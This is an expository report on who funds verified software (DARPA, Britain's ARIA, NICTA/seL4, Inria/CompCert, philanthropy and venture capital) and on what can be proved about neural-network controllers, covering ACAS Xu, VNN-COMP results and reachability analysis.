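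Neither of DARPA's two descriptions of the Capstone includes results. A 24-month project starting with the June 2025 announcement would finish around June 2027 and have time for only one or two test cycles of the usual length, so the MQ-9 can provide very few before-and-after comparisons. DARPA is planning further projects with the Army, the Navy and NASA. According to Mills and colleagues, the Army is considering a line of acquisitions instead of a single vehicle.

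A second scheme, the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator, pays for smaller, 18-month projects. A red team attacks a military system, engineers apply the formal methods tools, and a second assessment measures what changed and how much work it took. This is the HACMS design on a smaller scale, and several such projects would give a better idea of typical costs than one large aircraft can. DARPA's accounts differ on who receives the money. The report of its June 2025 colloquium says it goes to defence companies, while DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator* says it goes to the tool developers who work with them. The difference matters because a company that pays its own engineers to learn the tools is more likely to keep using them.

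At that colloquium, Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, said that "today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". Fisher, who by then ran the agency's software research office, claimed more modestly that the tools were proven and ready for widespread adoption. Even this goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the services still need to learn what the tools cost and how much expertise they require on a weapon in use, which is partly why the Capstone exists.

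In May 2026 DARPA asked industry and researchers for ideas about "Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods" (request DARPA-SN-26-71). According to Cleat's *RFI* (2026), a listing of government contracts, the agency wanted ways to match the level of assurance to a system's mission, cost and working life. Responses were due on 12 June.

The idea makes sense for a vehicle like the one in the earlier examples. The kernel needs the strongest proofs because everything else depends on it. The steering check needs functional correctness, which takes little work to prove for such a small program. A camera program that the kernel isolates might need only a memory-safe language. With agreed levels, a weapons office could write these distinctions into a contract, instead of asking for "formal methods" and leaving the contractor to choose the least demanding kind.

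A request like this collects ideas and doesn't commit DARPA to funding anything. The agency pays for research through separate calls for proposals. In a 2026 call, DARPA names formal methods as its preferred way to produce resilient software.

### Other government funders

DARPA's programmes draw on research that other agencies have funded. The National Science Foundation mostly gives grants to universities, often for work that has no customer yet. In 2016, for example, it began DeepSpec, a five-year, $10 million project in which four universities worked on specifying and verifying software components that fit together. DeepSpec cost about a tenth as much as HACMS. Both the foundation and DARPA funded CertiKOS, the verified multicore kernel from Yale. The division of labour is natural because the foundation can support a kernel for its scientific interest, while DARPA needs a system to use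 it in.

NASA develops tools for its own use. It created the monitoring language Copilot with Galois, and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses tools that DARPA paid for. NASA is also a partner in the Capstone. It is mainly interested in safety, as the Federal Aviation Administration was when it funded the ACAS X proofs. Both agencies needed to prevent aircraft crashes, including those not caused by an attack.

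The Air Force Research Laboratory does its own research on runtime assurance, and Kerianne Hobbs, first author of the survey discussed earlier, works there. The laboratory also administers contracts for DARPA, which provides the money and sets the goals. For example, the INSPECTA contract number in Hardin's slides, FA8750-24-9-1000, begins with the code for the laboratory's office in Rome, New York. A laboratory's name on a contract or report therefore doesn't mean that the laboratory paid for the project from its own budget.

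Funding for early-stage defence research has been falling. Department of Defense figures show that spending on applied research, the category under which HACMS was funded, fell from $7.55 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.25 billion in 2025. For 2026, the department requested $6.02 billion for applied research and $2.27 billion for basic research, the latter about 8% less than in 2025. It requested much more than in 2025 for later stages, including $39.7 billion for developing and demonstrating complete systems, an increase of 62%.

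These totals cover every field, including medicine and missiles, so they don't show how funding for verification changed. But if the pattern continues, a project like the MQ-9's may get funding more easily than one like seL4. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that Congress had not yet passed a defence appropriation for fiscal 2027.

### Strengths and weaknesses of paying for a mission

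Research done for a mission has to meet outside requirements, and it can fail to meet them. Academic projects usually choose their own program and write their own specification, and few hire anyone to attack the result. In HACMS, the vehicles, deadlines and attackers all came from outside, and the researchers had to deal with drivers, radios and old flight code that an academic project could have left out. Probably no one else would have paid for this work, since a university can't afford a helicopter and a contractor gains little from proving that its current product is insecure.

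The time limit suits verification less well. INSPECTA's drones need the multikernel, but the seL4 roadmap schedules the multikernel's proof for the third quarter of 2028, about a year after PROVERS is due to end. If the schedule holds, another funder will have to pay for the last part of the proof.

DARPA has partly made up for this by funding the same people again. Collins and seL4's developers have worked together for about fifteen years, first in HACMS, then in CASE and now in PROVERS. But the tools have changed between programmes. CASE used an architecture language called AADL, and INSPECTA is moving to SysML v2 because the major vendors support it. The team is also writing more components in Rust and switching from CAmkES to Microkit. Each of these choices is reasonable but means redoing work that DARPA had already paid for.

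Military priorities affect which problems get studied. HACMS assumed working hardware and concentrated on remote attackers. A carmaker worries at least as much about wet roads, slow brakes and failed sensors, and DARPA's attack tests provide little evidence about those. Outside researchers also can't check some of the results because they come from restricted military systems, although open platforms such as the DornerWorks drone allow some checking.

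Formal methods may not address the military's most common weaknesses. Cofer quotes a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that testers could easily take control of weapons under development, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. A proof could show that a program encrypts every message, but only if the requirements called for encryption. It would be much cheaper to start with better passwords and routine encryption.

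Maintenance fits this kind of funding worst. The Capstone's stated objectives are more secure software, faster approval, simpler testing and a guide to good practice, but not paying to keep the proofs up to date after a project ends. Adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of proof work, or $250,000 at the rate used above. A permanent team of four proof engineers would cost about $1 million a year. That is small next to the $97 million for HACMS, and AI agents may reduce it, but someone has to pay it every year the vehicle is in use. The MQ-9 entered service in 2007, but its Capstone project will last two years.

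## Who pays for verified software outside the United States government?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up in 2022, has copied much of DARPA's method. It gives a programme director a budget, a fixed end date and considerable freedom to change course. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Since the programme began, ARIA has replaced its main goal and cancelled the funding call that came closest to autonomous vehicles.

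### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, the first director, wanted to show that industry could use powerful AI in safety-critical work without having to trust it. Companies normally release such AI as a general-purpose chatbot. In ARIA's plan, the AI would instead work behind a "gatekeeper", which would allow its output to be used in the real world only with a proof that the output was safe.

For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system would then design a controller and produce a certificate, which is compact evidence that the controller meets the specification in the model. A small program would check the certificate, and the controller would run only if the certificate passed. ARIA also describes a monitor and a backup controller for use during operation,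 much like those in the Simplex architecture.

ARIA (2025) divided the work into tooling, machine learning and applications. The tooling teams would create languages for people and AI systems to write models, specifications and certificates, and software to store and check them. The machine-learning team would turn frontier AI into a general workflow that used these tools, and the applications teams would try it in real industries.

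ARIA's work on tooling began with theory. It lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, mostly at British universities but also in Pisa and Tallinn. Together they are meant to produce a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation. ARIA expected to fund three to six more teams for the software and user interfaces, with £14.2 million in total, according to *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect. These projects were to last 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue.

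The first applications projects had little to do with vehicles. The University of Oxford (2025) announced one that would use a probabilistic model checker to test AI systems that manage business processes. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

The largest single grant was to fund the machine-learning work. ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

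### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, both in his own judgement and in tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop, even without ARIA's funding. He told colleagues ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer raised the option of stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed to it.

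DARPA-style agencies are designed to make this kind of decision, and a conventional research council would probably have found it hard to stop so late. The decision did hurt the applicants, who had spent months competing for a grant that no longer existed.

ARIA had a second reason for turning to making society's software harder to attack. The gatekeeper was supposed to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such checks, but ARIA now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The original plan also assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says has proved wrong. If anyone can already use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper protects only those who choose to use one.

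The £18 million went to tooling. The xv6 proof described earlier supports Dalrymple's prediction, because a commercial coding agent wrote it without a specialised model from ARIA. But if an agent can write more than a million lines of proof with existing tools, it is unclear whether it needs the new ones in ARIA's plan.

ARIA argues that today's proof tools were built for people, who work slowly and keep their proofs in text files. It wants a database in which many agents can work on copies of the same model at once. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and would recheck only what a change affects. When two agents' changes conflicted, it would identify the condition they had violated instead of showing two versions of a text file. These features could help most with maintenance. It is unclear whether they would help enough to make engineers abandon Isabelle, Rocq or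 Lean, which have large libraries of existing proofs. ARIA has set itself a very high standard by comparing its ambition with the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most business databases.

### What the May 2026 thesis promises

ARIA's current thesis, written by the new director Nora Ammann, replaces the gatekeeper with the broader aim of using AI to make formal verification much faster and cheaper, and applying it to many more kinds of system. By the end of 2027, ARIA wants an open-source toolkit and some convincing demonstrations on important systems. It sets no targets for the number of systems, lines of code or users that would let an outsider judge success.

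Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a cybersecurity project, a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires. He cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can be made secure. ARIA had just hired HACMS' first manager, Kathleen Fisher, as its next chief executive.

ARIA dropped the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, although it let the existing projects finish. The cancelled call would have paid for work on systems in which software controls physical equipment, a category that includes autonomous vehicles. The thesis still lists car control units, robots and aircraft as possible later applications. ARIA hasn't decided whether to open another applications call in 2027, and a project that started then would have less than a year before the programme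 ended.

### The £20 million cybersecurity call

ARIA opened its cybersecurity call in May 2026 and planned to fund three to six "blue teams" at about £2.5–3.5 million each. These teams would build security-critical software and prove its main security properties with the help of AI. The targets could include firewalls for critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers themselves. One "red team" would receive £2–3 million to attack everything the blue teams built, and no organisation may take both roles.

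The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component against a stated specification and threat model. The red team, which can watch throughout, then has a week to try to break the component and report on its attempts. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA. The first cycle was due to begin on 1 September 2026 and the last to finish by the end of November 2027, which allows about eight cycles. If a team spends ARIA's upper estimate of £200,000 on computing in each cycle, the total will be £1.6 million, around half of a typical award, whereas the seL4 project spent nearly all its money on people.

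These cycles give the teams much quicker feedback than HACMS did, where 18 months passed between assessments. But the HACMS attackers had six weeks for each assessment, while ARIA's single red team has one. If the blue teams keep to the same calendar, it must attack all their systems in that week. The red team will benefit from watching the development beforehand, and ARIA expects it to use AI heavily. Even so, a failed one-week attack would be fairly weak evidence that a component can survive for the years it has to.

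ARIA limits its claim about what a proof could prevent to attacks that send data to a program and make it behave in a way its designers did not intend. This excludes phishing, bad configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Using two industry reports, ARIA estimates that these attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It values a "robust solution" at a trillion pounds a year or more. This figure is an upper bound because it assumes that defenders everywhere adopt verified software and that attackers don't switch to phishing.

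ARIA has since announced that it is funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It has said it will name the teams "in the coming months". ARIA originally planned to fund at most six blue teams and one red team. Eight blue teams at the minimum award would use the whole £20 million, leaving nothing for the red team, so either some awards are smaller than planned, the eight include the red team, or the budget has grown. The call remains open to more blue teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect gives the next deadline as 31 October 2026.

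### Who benefits from British money?

ARIA wants its cybersecurity teams to get their components widely used, through spin-off companies if necessary. Critics question how much of the benefit will stay in Britain. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, report a joint investigation by Democracy for Sale and the Guardian into ARIA's spending across all its programmes. Of the £400 million ARIA had allocated in two years, £52 million, or 13%, went to nine firms based in the United States and three American-owned firms that had just set up British branches. One branch was three weeks old when its £6 million project began.

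ARIA replied that more than 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, and that its contracts with foreign organisations bring skills and benefits to the country. Both figures can be true, particularly if ARIA counts the new branches as British. ARIA normally takes no shares or intellectual property in return for its money. Amin and Wichers understand that it charges a royalty on inventions commercialised abroad, but could not establish how this works in practice. ARIA is exempt from Britain's Freedom of Information Act, although it publishes whom it funds.

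The investigation did not examine Safeguarded AI in particular. A team's location matters less for tools that anyone may copy, and ARIA's tooling is open source or permissively licensed by default. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use it as training material, because a proof checker gives a model feedback that is harder to cheat than a set of tests. The largest of those companies are American, so they may gain as much from the toolkit as any British firm. However, teams may keep some of the cybersecurity components proprietary, and a successful one could end up in a company that British taxpayers paid to start but do not own.

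ARIA has not settled who will maintain the toolkit after 2027. Its thesis lists maintenance, documentation and governance among the questions ARIA is still trying to answer. seL4's developers have faced the same questions for more than a decade.

### How seL4 outlived its funders

The Australian government paid for most of the original seL4 proof through NICTA, a national research centre for information technology founded in 2002. NICTA gave its researchers long-term salaries, so they could spend years on a proof that no customer had ordered and that might have failed. A programme that required a demonstration every 18 months would probably not have taken that risk, since a half-finished kernel proof offers very little to demonstrate. DARPA joined only after the main theorem was complete.

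In July 2014, NICTA and General Dynamics, an American defence company that had bought a NICTA spin-off, released seL4 and its proofs as open source. Then, as its government funding ran out, NICTA merged into CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and became part of a division called Data61. Both decisions affected who controls the kernel today.

In May 2021, more than four years after the helicopter flight, CSIRO announced that it would stop supporting the seL4 group as Data61 focused more on artificial intelligence. seL4 was then the best-known verified kernel in the world. Gernot Heiser and others continued at UNSW Sydney, supported by the university and outside research contracts. The leaders of the verification work founded Proofcraft, which sells proof engineering as a service. Because seL4 was already open source, neither group needed CSIRO's permission to continue.

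The seL4 Foundation began in April 2020 under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Companies and universities pay to join, and the Foundation coordinates development, looks after the seL4 name and publishes the roadmap. Large new proofs still usually need a sponsor. HENSOLDT Cyber, a German security company, paid for the first proof on RISC-V. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the proof on 64-bit Arm. DARPA pays for some of the current proof work through INSPECTA.

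A sponsor pays for the proof it needs on the chip it uses, and the next sponsor may need a different chip. This helps explain why seL4's proofs cover some processors much better than others. The x86 version, for example, still has only the functional correctness proof.

Proof maintenance is harder to sell than a new theorem because customers may not notice any benefit from an update. Proofcraft does much of the maintenance, funded partly by the Foundation's members and partly by contracts for new proofs, which also keep the proof engineers employed between updates. No government has committed to paying for the proofs indefinitely. INSPECTA is due to end in September 2027, so the project will soon need another large contract to replace it.

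Users of seL4 don't have to help pay for its verification. The kernel's licence lets a company sell products based on seL4 without paying a fee, provided that it shares the source of any changes to the kernel itself with those who receive the product. NIO supports the seL4 Foundation as a member, but it could have used seL4 in its cars without paying for any of the proofs.

### Selling the tool, or paying through the product

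Inria paid the researchers who wrote the CompCert compiler and proved it correct. Researchers can use it free of charge, but companies have to buy a licence from AbsInt, a German firm that also provides support. AbsInt sells Astrée too, the analyser used to check the Airbus flight software. Researchers in Paris developed Astrée with public money.

A company that earns money from a tool has a reason to fix it, adapt it to new processors and answer aircraft suppliers' questions. The disadvantage is that CompCert's licence restricts who may build on it. Anyone can read the code and the proof, but a start-up must pay to ship products compiled with CompCert, so some users probably go back to GCC, which is free but unverified.

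In railways and aviation, the buyer of the finished product often pays for the proofs as part of the purchase price. The Paris transport operator, for example, bought a driverless control system for Metro line 14 that the supplier built using the B method. Airbus uses formal tools because they help it meet certification objectives at lower cost. Such customers routinely pay for decades of support because trains and aircraft stay in service that long. However, they pay only for what the product needs, and the resulting code and proofs are normally private, so outsiders can't reuse or check them.

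Large technology companies also employ their own verification teams. Amazon and Facebook started with model checking and static analysis, the cheaper methods described earlier, because faults in their services cost them money directly. They have published some of their tools, and their work improves tools that vehicle makers might use. But they focus on preventing their own losses, which occur mostly in data centres.

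### Philanthropy and venture capital

Donors have recently begun to pay for the upkeep of proof tools, which government programmes tend to neglect. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit started in 2023, employs engineers to develop the Lean proof assistant full time. Its early supporters include the Simons Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. It is planned to run for about five years, after which Lean is supposed to have a more permanent source of income. The AI for Math Fund, set up by Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets, announced about $18 million in grants in 2025 for datasets, software and research on AI and proof. Most of these donors are interested in mathematics, and vehicle software benefits only because it can use the same proof assistants.

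Venture capitalists have invested far more. Harmonic, a Californian company whose AI writes proofs in Lean, raised $100 million in July 2025 and another $120 million that November. Axiom Math, also a start-up, raised $64 million the same autumn. Harmonic's two rounds total more than twice what DARPA spent on HACMS in five years, and far more than ARIA's cancelled £18 million grant. This supports Dalrymple's view that private investors would pay for the machine learning anyway.

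Investors are funding companies that use AI to write proofs, betting that this will become a large business. Verified software is one of the markets these companies hope to enter, but so far they have mainly shown results in mathematics, where the theorem is usually given. A company can keep its model secret without weakening the proofs. But if it raises the price or closes, customers who depend on the model to repair their proofs after every software change could need another way to update them, though they would keep the proofs they already had. Ghost Locomotion, a self-driving company that helped found the seL4 Foundation, shut down in 2024 despite substantial venture funding.

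### What each funder leaves behind

The table sets out the usual terms. Individual contracts vary.

| Funder | Time horizon | Openness of results | Who owns the software | Who maintains it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 3–5 years | mixed; military parts are restricted | mostly the contractors | a military service or company, if one agrees |
| ARIA, tooling | to the end of 2027 | open by default | the teams, under open licences | undecided |
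| ARIA, cybersecurity | 10–15 months | mixed | the teams | the teams, spin-offs or partners |
| NICTA and CSIRO, for seL4 | over a decade | open from 2014 | several holders, under open licences | Proofcraft, UNSW Sydney and the Foundation's members |
| Inria, for CompCert | permanent research posts | readable, but commercial use needs a licence | Inria | Inria and AbsInt |
| Aircraft and rail customers | the life of the product | mostly private | the supplier | the supplier, under contract |
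| Venture capital | until a sale or flotation | models mostly private | the company | the company, while it lasts |

The public research institutes took the largest scientific risks, since seL4 and CompCert both came from people with long-term posts. DARPA was better at getting the results into real machines and having those machines attacked to test their security. ARIA is trying to build the tools and run the attacks within a three-and-a-half-year programme, and is relying on AI to make up for the lack of time.

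Only the industrial customers and AbsInt have a steady income tied to keeping verified software current. Open-source projects could have a steady income too if their users paid even a little. The four-person proof team estimated earlier would cost about $1 million a year. That would add around $3.30 to each car for a manufacturer that sells 300,000 a year, but for a fleet of 300 military drones it would come to more than $3,000 per aircraft every year. Carmakers are therefore the obvious candidates to pay for seL4's upkeep, but each would be better off if a competitor paid instead.

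## What can be proved about a neural network in the control loop?

seL4's sponsors pay for proofs about code, but in a neural network the code is the easy part. A program that runs a small network multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this for each layer. A proof of functional correctness would show that the program does this arithmetic properly, whatever weights it loads. But the weights come from training, and they determine what the vehicle does. If training left one weight with the wrong sign, so that a car braked harder as the gap ahead grew, the code would still be correct. CompCert would compile it faithfully, and seL4 would protect it from tampering.

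Someone has to prove properties of the trained function itself. This is most feasible when the network has a few inputs with a physical meaning, such as distance and speed, because engineers can write the specification in the same terms. They can require, for example, that the network never command acceleration when the gap is below a certain distance. They can't write a specification this way for camera images, because no single pixel means anything on its own.

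### Bounds and splits

The step that replaces negative sums with zero is called ReLU: ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1, but a tool needs a method that also works on networks nobody can understand by reading them.

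The simplest method is to push intervals through the network. If x is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1. Adding these intervals gives a sum between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The method ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x and so can't both be 1.

Splitting the problem by the sign of x recovers that fact. If x is zero or positive, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x. In both cases y is between 0 and 1, so the property holds for every input.

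Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its two end points. Using this line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the property follows without splitting into cases. This method is linear bound propagation, in which a tool carries such lines through the network layer by layer. The lines are only approximate, since at z = 0 the line gives 0.5 where ReLU gives 0, and these errors add up over many neurons.

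Most leading tools combine the two ideas in a method called branch-and-bound. The tool computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. If they don't, it picks a neuron whose input could be either positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an input that violates the property, or run out of time.

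Each split can double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, one split often settles the signs of many other neurons. In their experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

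### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system described earlier. Its table of scores needed more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

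Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. During the search, it lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent, then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times.

The researchers wrote ten properties and checked each on between one and 45 of the networks, for a total of 171 queries. Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The 166 completed queries took about ten days of computing. One proved property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead in certain situations.

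All but one of the counterexamples concerned a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. On review, this property turned out to be too strict. The violations were acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The remaining counterexample revealed a real fault, in which one network disagreed with the table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had also suggested this fault, and the researchers said that retraining would address it.

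None of the ten properties says that the two aircraft miss each other. They all concern what one network advises at one moment.

### How far the tools have come

Researchers now compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the 116-second limit for each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Even at the full 116 seconds per query, a tool would have needed six hours in total, compared with ten days for a slightly smaller set in 2017. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which two of the three tools used.

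The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95%. The share falls to 92% without the 1,080 queries about two tiny text classifiers, which have about 4,000 weights each. The results for some benchmarks, including three from a secondary track, show that network size is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Inputs | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
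|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Older benchmarks, rewritten to be harder | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,000 | 171 of 220 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

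VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries let only a single pixel vary. The transformer benchmark leaves out queries that a basic method could already answer. The rewritten benchmark replaces existing networks with ones that compute the same function but have more neurons whose sign is undecided. This makes the proof harder even though the function is just as safe. An engineer can use the same effect in the other direction by training a controller so that few of its neurons are undecided, and some training methods already aim for this.

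The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, because a wrong answer is worse than none. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers. The organisers counted 5 from NeuralSAT, 2 from CORA and 55 from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and whose developer calls its positive results unsound. For these counts, the organisers accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no allowance for rounding when they reran it. When they allowed a rounding difference of one part in a million, the counts rose to 17 for NeuralSAT, 20 for CORA and 437 for SobolBox, and they also counted 19 wrong answers from NNV and 2 from PyRAT.

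The strict scoring also gave credit for some answers that can't have been right. On the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, NNV received points for proving 190 properties and α,β-CROWN for disproving 29, so their results must conflict on at least 19. This may be because NNV's statistical mode for large networks offers only probabilistic guarantees. In another benchmark, where the designers had deliberately made all 50 properties false and hidden the counterexamples, CORA reported 18 of the properties as proved.

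*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes new rules meant to prevent such contradictions. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's claim only if it satisfies the original specification exactly in a fixed version of the software that runs the network. If the counterexample's output is off by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but rival tools aren't penalised. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck, which had not competed the year before.

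These tools also require more trust than a proof assistant. They usually report only that the property holds, so the whole tool, including its code for the graphics processor, is part of the trusted computing base. Kaulen and colleagues name independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Adding the physics

A network can give sensible advice at every moment checked and still lead a vehicle into danger over many decisions. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) therefore distinguishes open-loop verification, which covers only the network's inputs and outputs, from closed-loop verification, which covers the network and the moving vehicle together. Closed-loop verification is often harder.

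One approach is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in after each step. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane, with x between −1 and 1. At each step a small network computes the correction

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x),

which equals −0.5x, and the vehicle moves to x + u. The distance from the centre halves every time, so after ten steps it is at most about a millimetre. But a tool that stores only intervals knows just that x is between −1 and 1 and that u is between −0.5 and 0.5. It concludes that the new position is between −1.5 and 1.5. Its bound grows by half at every step and reaches almost 58 metres after ten.

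Good tools avoid this by tracking how u depends on x. CROWN-Reach, for example, describes the network with straight-line bounds like those above and the motion with polynomials that carry an explicit error term. Some error remains and tends to grow with each step, so these tools work best over short periods and from small starting regions.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition for such tools, in which teams applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. Applying a tool to a benchmark does not necessarily mean proving the property. The benchmarks show the size of problem researchers are working on. The largest, an aeroplane and a quadrotor, have 12 state variables each. The table lists three simpler ones.

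| System | State variables | Neural controller | Time covered | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | 50 |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers | 20 s | 20 |
| Simplified car driving to a target | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 s | 50 |

The starting regions are small. The simplified car begins somewhere in a square with sides of 0.05 units, or 5 cm if the units are metres. A proof for that square does not cover a car that starts a metre away.

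The length of time a proof covers matters just as much. In the cruise-control benchmark, the following car starts at least 79 m behind the lead car, which then brakes at about 2 m/s². The following car must stay back by 10 m plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 m at its initial speed. By a rough calculation, a car that ignored the lead car and held its speed would still be 67 m behind after five seconds and would break the rule only after about 6.6 seconds. So a five-second proof would rule out a network that accelerated hard towards the car in front, but it wouldn't show that the network ever brakes.

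Tools may also analyse a slightly different system from the one in the benchmark. One of the four, immrax, handles only controllers that react continuously, so its analysis leaves out the interval between decisions. In the earlier braking example, an interval of a tenth of a second added 2.8 m to the required gap.

### Certificates for unlimited time

To prove properties over unlimited time, researchers often train a second network as a certificate. The certificate may be a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. It may also be a barrier function, used here only to prove that the vehicle never leaves a safe region, not to correct commands.

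The first network in this section already works as a Lyapunov function for the vehicle in its lane. It computes the absolute value of x, which halves at each step, so a vehicle that starts within a metre of the centre stays within a metre forever. A tool can establish this by checking one step from every starting point, without following the vehicle through many steps.

The tool checks the certificate at every state in the region, so nobody has to trust the training that produced it. Researchers turn this check into an ordinary query by joining the controller, a model of the motion and the certificate into one larger network. The certificate benchmark in the first table, cersyve, consists of such networks for standard control tasks. Of its 12 certificates, six were valid and six were invalid. An invalid certificate doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, since a different certificate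 might still work.

Another benchmark in the same competition concerned a small drone that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables. α,β-CROWN resolved all 80 queries, and the stability condition held in 68 of them. To keep the queries simple, the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to a system containing that network, and extending them to the drone would require a bound on how far the network's behavior differs from the drone's.

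Sometimes a certificate follows from the physics and doesn't have to be trained. The earlier braking proof covers any controller that brakes whenever the gap is below the threshold, which is about 42.8 m at 20 m/s. So if a network chooses between accelerating and braking, it is enough to prove that it always brakes below the threshold. The car is then safe indefinitely, under the same assumptions as before.

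The threshold depends on the square of the speed, which the competition's original language for properties could not express directly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists such limits on what a property can express as a current challenge, along with scale. An engineer can work around this limit by dividing the speed range into slices. For speeds between 19.9 and 20 m/s, the tool would check that the network brakes at every gap up to 42.9 m, which is at most half a metre more than the formula requires. Covering speeds from 0 to 50 m/s would take 500 such queries, each with two inputs, which is fewer inputs than in ACAS Xu. A version of the language released in 2026 allows nonlinear formulas, though the tools don't yet support all of it.

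A network trained to imitate the braking rule would probably fail some of these queries at first, because it would place the boundary slightly wrong. The counterexamples would show where the boundary was off. Training the network to brake a metre or two early would leave room for such errors.

### The network that runs on the computer

These tools usually prove facts about a network that computes with real numbers, but the vehicle's computer rounds. Rounding affected the braking proof too, but it is more complicated in networks because they compute long sums, and the results can depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms.

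In the common 32-bit format, for example, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1 either way. Graphics processors split sums among many parallel units, so the order of addition can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

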